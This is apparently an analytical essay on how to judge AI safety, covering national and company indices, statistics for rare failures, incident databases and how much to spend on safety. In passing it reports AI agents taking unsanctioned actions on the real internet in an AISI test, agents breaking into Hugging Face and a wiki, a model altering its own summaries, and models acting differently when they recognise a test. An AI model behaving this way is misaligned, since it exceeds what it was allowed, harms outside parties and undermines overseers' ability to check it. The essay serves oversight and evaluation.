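The World Internet Conference has its headquarters in Beijing. Its founders in 2022 included GSMA, which represents mobile network operators, and China's national computer emergency response centre (World Internet Conference, 2025). All 11 members of the assessment's writing group work for the conference or for Chinese institutions, and China is one of the countries they assessed.

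Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Zeng Yi lead the programme behind the assessment. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and co-chairs the conference's AI committee, according to a World Internet Conference (2025) announcement. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, SaferAI and British universities contributed text or comments, but the list of contributors includes no one from a leading American developer.

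Authorship could influence which facts were chosen, even if the assessors judged each one fairly. Registering AI systems has its own indicator, but legal protection for whistleblowers is not among the 130 facts. The Future of Life Institute's index features whistleblowing prominently, and Colville writes that many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy. A Western team might have chosen different facts that favoured its own countries.

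The World Internet Conference limits the harm its comparison could do by not giving countries overall scores or ranks. It also publishes its tier criteria, so another team could repeat the work. A second Chinese index does rank countries. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) announced in July that China came second in the world for AI governance. It credits China with balanced growth, sharing the benefits of AI, and managing risks, so the ranking measures much more than safety.

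### National rules and developers' practice

A good result for a country is weak evidence about its companies, as France shows. EU obligations for general-purpose models have applied there since August 2025, and the World Internet Conference counts EU law in France's favour. Yet Mistral, a French company, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. These results are compatible because the law sets requirements for every developer that offers models in the EU, while the index grades what each company has done and disclosed. A company might also satisfy a regulator with documents that the index's reviewers don't see.

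The pattern in the United States is closer to the reverse. Colville writes that no comprehensive federal rule guarantees public disclosure of AI incidents, but OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several. They also have the two highest scores in the index.

Rules can even reduce what a developer discloses. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, built a public list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found. According to Colville, the company later removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases. The Chinese government regulates how companies disclose such flaws.

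The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 releases by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested others privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, which might also be low because counting releases gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model.

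Averages of company scores by country depend on how companies are classified and hide differences within each country. In the Future of Life Institute's latest index, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, if Google DeepMind counts as American. If it counts as British, Britain ranks first with 2.01, which is the score of that one company. xAI, an American company, scored lower than the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The gap between the best and worst American companies is almost twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages.

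A ministry that wants to know how well its residents are protected from accidents would do better to start with the models they use. If 80% of a country's chatbot use involved foreign models whose safeguards caught 90% of dangerous medical advice, and the rest involved a domestic model whose safeguards caught 40%, the safeguards would catch 80% overall, assuming dangerous advice was equally common on all the models. The domestic developer's safeguards would account for a tenth of the advice caught.

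## Judging safety when failures are rare

Funders want to know whether safety work prevents disasters, but papers, staff, budgets and grades measure this only indirectly. Counting disasters is more direct, but the count for the worst kinds is zero so far, which gives little information about whether the work is preventing them.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%. If a year passes without one, neither has much reason to change their mind, because the first thought this 99% likely and the second 90% likely. An observer who had considered the two experts equally likely to be right should now give the first a 52% chance of being right. Ten years without a catastrophe would raise that to only 72%, assuming the annual risk stayed the same.

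### The rule of three

Tests produce evidence faster than calendar years do, because testers can run a model thousands of times. Suppose a model fails on each run with probability p, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

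(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. It gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher than the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. The 95% is not the probability that the model is safe.

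| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 |

A thousand runs without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If customers used the model a million times a day, it could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. A single failure in the thousand runs would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

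Testers need fewer runs if they accept less confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control software trained by trial and error, uses the same formula and finds that about 45 runs of a simulated robot without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Reaching 95% confidence would take 59 runs.

### The parallel with self-driving cars

Carmakers faced this problem before AI developers did. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a single death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, travelling day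 and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years.

Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers. The company could learn much more about injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths. Just under 4 million miles without an injury would have been enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

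No real fleet has a perfect record, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to travel to measure their death rate to within 20%. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, they would have to travel 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise needs about 96 deaths. That would take the 100 cars 400 years, and safer cars would take even longer because deaths would be rarer.

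Safety is in some ways harder to judge for AI models than for self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock could measure exposure in miles and use human drivers' record as a benchmark. There is no agreed unit of exposure for AI agents, whose tasks can last a minute or a week, and no human rate of losing control of an AI system to compare against.

### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, that the failure rate stays constant, that the tests resemble real use, and that testers notice every failure. Tests of AI models often violate all four assumptions.

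Independence fails when testers reuse prompts. If they run each of 100 prompts ten times, and the model treats a prompt much the same way each time, they have learned less than 1,000 separate prompts would have taught them. Survey statisticians correct for this with the formula

effective n = n/(1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of runs per prompt and r is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth about 182, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 1.6%.

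The failure rate changes whenever the developer changes the model. Three million runs without a failure are evidence about the version tested, and strictly speaking the count returns to zero with the next update. A new tool or a new kind of customer can have the same effect. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops guarantees about the chance that an AI agent completes a multi-step task within a set number of attempts. It warns that they hold only under assumptions that audits do not test, including the assumption that results carry over to other conditions. It also warns that changing those assumptions can change the guarantee substantially.

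Attackers deliberately violate the third assumption. Suppose one prompt in ten million defeats a model's safeguards. Testers who try 10,000 prompts at random will almost certainly miss it, and their estimate of the average failure rate will be correct. But an attacker searches for the prompt that works, uses it every time, and may publish it. For anyone who copies it, the failure rate is close to 100%. Skilled testers also search for such prompts, but Kasirzadeh points out that they may be less creative than malicious users, and that people may use a released model very differently from how it was tested.

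Testers also miss failures. If they recognise only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so 1,000 apparently clean runs support only a rate below 0.6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) stresses that the scoring rule determines what counts as a failure, so a stricter judge finds a higher rate. It also proves that, for any fixed scoring rule and limited number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result cannot be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. Collecting several kinds of evidence may not help if the model recognises that it is being tested and follows a single strategy throughout, because all the evidence then reflects that strategy.

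### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

Testers may find plenty of failures and still miss the type that matters most. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a way to limit this risk. It estimates the chance that the next session will contain a failure of a type that has not yet come up:

R = Σ Nₘ/N,

where N is the number of sessions in the whole population, Nₘ is the number with failure type m, and the sum covers only the types that testers have not seen. If a population of 10,000 sessions contained three unseen types, occurring in 20, 5 and 5 sessions, R would be 0.3%.

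Testers don't know Nₘ for a failure they haven't seen, so the method calculates an upper bound from the sessions they have examined. The bound is valid whenever they stop, which matters because people tend to stop when the results look good. To check the bound, the researchers treated 4,961 recorded sessions as the whole population, so that they knew the true answer, and simulated 1,000 evaluations of 3,000 sessions each.

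Testers can estimate the chance of finding a new type of failure from the failures they have already seen. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions tested. If 12 types of failure each occurred once in 3,000 sessions, the chance of a new type in the next session would be about 0.4%. Many one-off failures therefore suggest that more types remain to be found. The estimate doesn't measure how harmful an unseen failure would be, and it assumes that future sessions resemble the tested ones.

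### Near misses

Disasters usually require several things to go wrong, and some of these go wrong often enough to count. If analysts can estimate the chance cᵢ that near miss i would have become a disaster, the expected number of disasters is

D = Σ cᵢ.

Suppose a year brings eight near misses that each had a 1% chance of becoming a disaster and two that each had a 10% chance. The expected number of disasters is 0.28, even though none happened. The two more serious events account for 0.20 of that, so a plain count of ten near misses would be a poor indicator.

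The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used this approach since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. When a pump fails at a power station, for example, analysts use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that further failures would have damaged the reactor core. They generally class the event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

A near miss can reveal how a serious accident could happen. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators recognised the problem after about 20 minutes. In March 1979, the same type of failure occurred at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

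Aviation had a similar warning in 1974, when a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly avoided hitting a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning, which could have been a collective good, never reached TWA. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA flight made the same mistake on the same approach and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and others can report such events.

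Near misses predict disasters only under certain conditions, the most important being that both have the same causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken its improving record on personal injuries for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. Fewer people were slipping and falling, but those accidents have different causes from explosions. Similarly, a drop in the number of rude or inaccurate chatbot answers is weak evidence that agents are less likely to escape their operators' control.

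Analysts also need a reasonable estimate of how often the remaining defences would hold. Nuclear engineers can model failures by studying pumps and valves that have been in service for decades. No comparable model exists for AI agents, and a more capable agent might defeat a defence that stopped its predecessor. Finally, people have to record near misses consistently. NASA treats the number of voluntary reports as a minimum for the number of events, because it doesn't know how many go unreported.

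### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found safety failures while testing AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge set in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs across seven models.

The agents took 19 such actions in all, but dividing 19 by 122 would not give the share of runs affected, because some runs contained several. The correct share is 10 out of 122, or 8.2%. To find the uncertainty, one can use Wilson's formula for a proportion p̂ observed in n runs:

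(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 4.5% to 14.4%. AISI attributes 2 of the actions to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
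| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The other five models had no failures, but each had about nine runs, and nine clean runs rule out only a failure rate above 28%. Any of the five could behave as badly as Mythos 5 did and still have had no failures in this test.

These intervals are also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. AISI says the cases clustered into a few connected behaviours, and some agents found and used what an earlier agent had left behind. If this made the 122 runs only as informative as 41 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to about 3% to 21%.

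The 8.2% comes from a particular test and is not an estimate for ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

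The result still shows that the behaviour is possible, and one run would have been enough to show that. AISI found that the event caused no real-world harm, so it is best classed as a near miss. To use it in the formula for D, an analyst would need the probability that it would have caused harm. AISI says only that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert, not on a technical barrier.

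AISI noticed the problem through general security monitoring, because it had no system for watching this evaluation as it ran. It is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Until it finishes, the lack of such incidents in earlier records is weak evidence that none occurred.

### What a rising count of incidents can mean

Several public databases record AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from people. Its editors review them and group news stories about the same event so that it counts once. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds cases automatically in news articles. The AIAAIC Repository also includes controversies about AI and other automated systems.

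Incident totals differ partly because organizations define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes events in which harm nearly occurred. The OECD counts only events that caused actual harm as incidents, and calls those that could plausibly have led to harm "hazards". The World Internet Conference also requires consequences such as injury, property loss or infringement of rights. AISI's case would fit the AI Incident Database's definition more easily than the other two.

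The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index reported that the AI Incident Database had recorded 233 incidents for 2024, up 56% from the year before. It's tempting to conclude that AI became more dangerous, but the number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share recorded.

The table shows four ways in which 100 recorded incidents could become 200.

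| | Uses | Harmful events per 1,000 uses | Share recorded | Recorded incidents | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| More use | 2 million | 1 | 10% | 200 | 2,000 |
| More dangerous models | 1 million | 2 | 10% | 200 | 2,000 |
| Better reporting | 1 million | 1 | 20% | 200 | 1,000 |
| More use, safer models, better reporting | 4 million | 0.25 | 20% | 200 | 1,000 |

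Harm to the public doubles in two of the four cases and does not increase in the other two. To tell the cases apart, a funder needs at least an estimate of usage and of the share of failures that get recorded. News reports are a particularly poor guide to that share, because journalists may lose interest in a type of failure once it becomes common.

OpenAI's disclosures show how much reporting can change in a few months. On 16 September 2026 the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. Any employee can now flag a case. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report. By November, OpenAI had also extended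 monitoring to most settings in which people use its frontier models. These changes should increase the share of incidents that become public, even if the models behave no worse.

OpenAI published six reports with the framework, but they cover more than six incidents. One report alone covers 27 instances in which a model altered summaries it used to continue its work. The company says the reports don't show how often misalignment occurs, and NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* adds that OpenAI did not present them as a full account of the cases it knows about.

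The dates are misleading too. A graph by date of disclosure would show a sudden burst in September 2026, but the earliest of the six cases happened in October 2025, so a graph by date of occurrence would spread them over almost a year. Graphing by occurrence is better for studying how models behave, but the most recent months will always look too safe because some of their incidents haven't been disclosed yet.

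### The July ranking and the incidents that followed

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index ranked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta highest. A wave of disclosures about failures among these companies followed shortly afterward, so high grades do not seem to mean few failures.

At least three of the four did not. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and further cases followed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also recently reported similar incidents, months after they happened. The institute had not graded Moonshot AI.

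This comparison doesn't refute the index, because it is unfair to the leading companies. Their models are among the most capable, and a weaker agent might not manage to break into anything. They also run more tests and let outsiders run more, so they have more chances to find problems. Finally, the index gives companies credit for openness when they disclose incidents, so high grades and disclosed incidents would be correlated even if safeguards made no difference.

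Suppose one developer has 10 incidents in a year, detects six and publishes all six. Another has 20, detects two and publishes one. Judged by published incidents, the second developer would look six times as safe, although it had twice as many incidents. If a low-ranked company publishes no incidents, it could therefore have had none, failed to detect them or detected them without publishing them.

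These explanations don't fully excuse the top companies. According to NDTV, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

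The wiki episode and several of OpenAI's six cases happened before the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so they cannot be used to test whether the July grades predicted later behaviour. They do suggest that the reviewers graded OpenAI without knowing about them, and a company's score for information sharing is hard to trust if the reviewers cannot see what it withheld.

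The July attack on Hugging Face is a better test of prediction because it happened after the index had stopped collecting evidence. The attack is evidence against reading OpenAI's second place as an assurance that its models were under control. But reviewers had given OpenAI only a D+ for its plans to control advanced systems, and the index had advised the company to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before, rather than after, its staff used a model widely. Second place meant that most competitors appeared to be worse, so OpenAI could still have a serious failure.

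Incidents cannot be an independent check on the index indefinitely, because they are also one of its indicators. If reviewers lower OpenAI's next grade because of the Hugging Face attack, that grade will agree with the incident record because it was partly based on it. A fair test would have to compare each edition only with incidents after its cut-off date.

It would also have to test the companies' agents under the same conditions. An outside evaluator could give every developer's agents the same tasks, tools and monitoring, as AISI partly did, but it would need many more runs. Reliably distinguishing a developer whose agents overstep in 8% of runs from one whose agents do so in 4% would take about 550 independent runs per developer.

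### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

In a rare case from public health, a disaster tested an index of preparedness soon after its publication. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, released the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. New Zealand was 35th and Vietnam 50th.

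COVID-19 began to spread within months. The United States eventually recorded more than a million deaths, and Britain also suffered heavily, while New Zealand kept its death rate very low. Aitken and colleagues (*Journal of Infection*, 2020) concluded that the index predicted the burden of the disease in the wrong direction, since countries with higher scores had fared worse.

The early comparisons had two flaws. They ignored differences in age structure and in how completely countries recorded deaths. For example, Country A is rich, has an old population and records nearly every death, while Country B is poor, has a young population and records only a fifth of them. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, so a fair comparison has to consider how many deaths to expect given each country's age structure.

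| Deaths per 100,000 people | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 285 | 40 |
| Actual | 300 | 200 |
| Expected from age structure | 400 | 100 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected | 0.75 | 2 |

A looks about seven times as bad as B in the recorded figures, but B did worse after both corrections. Ledesma and colleagues made similar corrections in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, using estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number in normal times). They found that countries with higher scores had tended to do better after all, though the United States still did much worse than its score suggested. Some of the researchers had helped produce the index, so they had a stake in the result, but the corrections are reasonable regardless.

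However, a 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* used different outcomes and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection, or deaths among those infected, after adjusting for factors such as age. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another, but the index largely left out trust.

The index measured the capacity to respond, and its defenders argue that it could not predict whether leaders would use that capacity. This limits its usefulness, because a minister who wants to know how many people would die needs to know whether the plans will work under pressure. Similarly, a developer may have an excellent procedure for shutting down a dangerous model but managers who hesitate to use it.

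Researchers could have this dispute only because the virus reached almost every country and demographers could estimate the deaths that governments had missed. Researchers still disagreed, partly because they chose their outcomes and adjustments after the pandemic had begun. The Future of Life Institute could avoid some of that disagreement by stating with each edition which kinds of incident it expects to be rarer at companies with higher grades, and how it would adjust for usage, capability and disclosure.

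## Valuing benefits that fall on everyone, and deciding how much is enough

Even if a funder knew exactly how much an extra safety project would reduce the risk of disaster, it would still have to decide whether the reduction was worth the money. Much safety work has no buyers to make that judgement, so someone has to add up what the work is worth to everyone it protects.

### Samuelson's condition

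In *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a collective good a society should supply. It should keep adding to the supply until the next unit costs as much as that unit is worth to everyone together:

MB₁(Q) + MB₂(Q) + … + MBₙ(Q) = MC(Q).

Here Q is the amount supplied, MBᵢ is the marginal benefit to person i (what one more unit is worth to that person), and MC is the marginal cost of the unit. The benefits are added because everyone enjoys the same unit of a collective good. With bread, each buyer's own benefit has to cover the price, because only one person can eat the loaf.

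Suppose five developers could fund up to five safety projects, each costing 10. The most useful project comes first, so each later project adds less than the one before.

| Project | Worth to each developer | Worth to all five | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 60 | 10 |
| Second | 8 | 40 | 10 |
| Third | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Fourth | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| Fifth | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The group should fund four projects, which together cost 40 and bring benefits of 140. But a developer acting alone would pay for the first project and stop, because the second costs 10 and is worth only 8 to that developer. Once one developer has funded the first project, nobody funds another, and the group's net gain is 50 instead of 100. The shortfall is larger if outsiders also benefit. If the fifth project were also worth 6 to the public, its total value would be 11, and it would be worth funding.

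Prices do not reveal these values. If a loaf costs $3, everyone who buys one values it at $3 or more, and people who like bread more buy more of it. But all five developers receive the same four projects, whatever each thinks the projects are worth, so their behaviour doesn't distinguish a developer that would have paid 12 from one that would have paid nothing.

Asking developers is also unreliable. As Samuelson warned, if they pay in proportion to the values they report, they will be tempted to report low ones. If one claims the fourth project is worthless, the other four still report 12 in total, which covers the cost, and the fifth developer gets the project free. If two do this, the reports total only 9, and the group loses a project worth 15. When someone else is paying, developers are tempted to exaggerate instead.

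Edward Clarke proposed a remedy in 1971. Each developer pays a fixed share of the cost, here 2, so it can't save money by understating a project's value. A developer whose report changes the decision also pays a tax equal to what the others lose as a result. If one developer thought the fourth project worthless, it could block the project by exaggerating its loss of 2. But it would then owe a tax of 4, because each of the other four would have gained 1, so it would do better to accept the loss. The scheme fails if developers collude. It also assumes that they know what a project is worth to them, which they probably don't for research on disasters that have never happened.

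### Who gets the credit for harm that did not happen

People saved by a filter that prevented an attack will never find out, so those who benefit most from a safeguard can't say what it was worth. Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell whether prevention worked. Before 1 January 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on repairing software that could not handle the new date. Little went wrong, and critics called the effort a waste because countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. Defenders replied that those countries relied less on computers and used software that others had already repaired. If so, comparing them with the countries that prepared more would understate what the repairs achieved, because the less prepared countries benefited too.

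Overlapping safeguards make it even harder to assign credit. Suppose criminals try 1,000 times to make a dangerous virus with the help of an AI model. A filter stops 90% of the attempts, account monitoring stops 80% of the rest, and companies that sell DNA refuse half of the remaining orders. Ten attempts succeed, so the three safeguards together stop 990.

| Safeguard | Attempts it would stop alone | Extra attempts that would succeed without it | Average contribution |
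|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 900 | 90 | 435 |
| Account monitoring | 800 | 40 | 360 |
| Checks by DNA sellers | 500 | 10 | 195 |
| Total | 2,200 | 140 | 990 |

If each supplier claimed every attempt its safeguard would have stopped alone, the claims would add up to more than twice the number of attempts. If each claimed only the attempts that would succeed without its safeguard, most of the avoided harm would be credited to nobody. The last column uses a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It adds the safeguards one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes when it is added, so the credit always adds up to the right total.

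The best figure depends on the decision. A developer thinking of dropping its monitoring should look at the 40 extra attempts that would succeed, while a group dividing the bill for all three safeguards might prefer the averages. If the filter and the monitoring were both perfect, the developer could drop either one without harm, but dropping both would let 500 attempts through. This could happen if two developers each dropped their own safeguard because they were relying on the other's.

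### Substitutes for a price

Adoption by rivals can substitute for a price. If four companies each spend $2 million to use a method that a fifth has published, they presumably expect it to be worth at least $8 million to them in total. But that figure leaves out the public's benefit, and the companies may want the method for reasons other than safety. Training on human feedback, for example, spread through the industry partly because it made chatbots more useful. Rivals may also pass over a method that is very valuable to the public because it would bring them nothing.

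Experts can estimate the benefit to the public, though they disagree widely. Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets, and the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question (reported in Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). Valuing a safety project also requires knowing how much it reduced that risk, and AI experts aren't necessarily good at estimating that.

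Surveys can also ask members of the public what they would pay. Economists have used such surveys for decades to value wildlife and clean air, but the answers often ignore the size of the benefit. In a 1993 study by Desvousges and colleagues, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A household might offer as much to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1.9% as to cut it to 1%.

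Studying how people handle risks to themselves avoids some of these problems. If 100,000 workers each accept $100 less in pay for a job with a one in 100,000 lower chance of death, they together give up $10 million to avoid one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and US government agencies use figures of about $10 million or more. This is the closest thing to a market price for safety, but it measures what people will pay to protect themselves, not strangers or future generations.

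### A third of the research budget

Setting a target does not require putting a value on the benefits. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

The 25 researchers cite estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. They also argue that the main problems, such as overseeing models that can exploit weaknesses in their tests, will probably not disappear as models improve, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. These are good reasons to spend more, but they don't show that the right amount is a third rather than a fifth or a half. Bengio and colleagues describe a third as comparable to what the same organisations spend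 on capabilities. The two amounts would be equal only if another third went to capabilities and the rest to something else. If all the rest went to capabilities, safety would receive half as much as capabilities.

The target covers reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities and building defences against misuse, so a developer could reach it with relatively little research on keeping control of advanced AI. But it applies only to research and development, not to the routine operation of safeguards. Anthropic estimates that safety used about 6% of its research computing power in one week, a share that would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third.

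A fixed share also doesn't change with the evidence. A company with a research budget of $9 billion would owe $3 billion whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% or 10%, and whether its safety teams were making rapid progress or none. A fixed norm is easy to state and hard to negotiate down, which may suit a public appeal, but a regulator would want a way to adjust it.

### A legal minimum for safety computing power

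*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposes minimum shares of computing power that a government could require developers to devote to certain uses, and could revise. Developers might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for anything else. The main aim is to slow the development of more capable models while letting companies keep earning money.

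The 25% is much stricter than the one-third norm because it is a share of all computing power, not just of what is left after serving customers. A developer with 100 units would have 30 left after serving customers, and 25 of those would go to safety, compared with 10 under the one-third norm.

Safety research would have to be public to count towards the minimum. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to distinguish it from capability research, and publication reduces the need to do so. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its products would pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor. Publication would thus make disguised capability work a collective good, which removes the reward for disguising it.

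Too much openness could make the research less useful, because a company might keep its best models and code out of any experiment it had to publish. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests allowing exceptions approved by outside auditors. It also suggests raising the minimum gradually, starting at about 5%, which is low enough to do little harm if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. The minimum would rise to perhaps 25% once the work was producing safety results without too much progress in capabilities. In its forecasts, the group assumes that safety work at 25% would still help capabilities as much as giving capabilities research another 5% of computing power directly.

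This schedule depends on how productive safety work turns out to be, but not directly on the probability of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's preferred system, which would take longer to prepare, does depend on that probability. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, which would have to stay below a limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month. A company with more dangerous models would have to do more safety work or slow down. A proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also depends on risk. It would encourage companies to move resources to either safety or spreading the use of existing AI, but only after automated AI research had passed a risk threshold.

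### Jones's calculation of optimal spending

Jones, an economist at Stanford, does try to value the benefits. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. How much people should spend also depends on how far the money would reduce the risk.

At the best level of spending, according to Jones,

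s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk and δ is the probability of extinction. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, and $10 million divided by $56,000 is about 180. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so s is about 1.8%.

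This is Samuelson's condition for a country of identical people. Each person's spending protects everyone, and the calculation counts all of that protection.

For a fuller answer, Jones has to assume how the risk falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here x is total spending, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of the risk that spending can remove, and α determines how quickly it does so. In his main case, the risk is 1% and arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,000 per American per year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

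The next table shows the best share of GDP to spend per year at other levels of risk and effectiveness, calculated from his equation with his other assumptions unchanged.

| Risk without spending | A year's GDP removes 10% of the removable risk | Removes 20% | Removes 50% | Removes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 9% |
| 1% | 0% | 7% | 16% | 13% |
| 2% | 8% | 22% | 23% | 16% |
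| 5% | 33% | 40% | 33% | 21% |

A higher risk always justifies spending at least as much as a lower one. As safety work becomes more effective, the best amount to spend on it first rises and then falls, because very effective work removes most of the risk at low cost. A government that finds safety research more productive than it had thought might therefore be right to spend less on it.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the best amount was zero in 13% of simulations.

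Each simulation behind these averages finds the best amount for a society that knows the risk and how effective its spending will be. A government has to choose before it knows either, so its best choice isn't generally the average of those amounts. Jones also picked the ranges himself, so the 65% is not the probability that spending 1% of GDP is justified. He says in an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school that he cannot give the exact right number.

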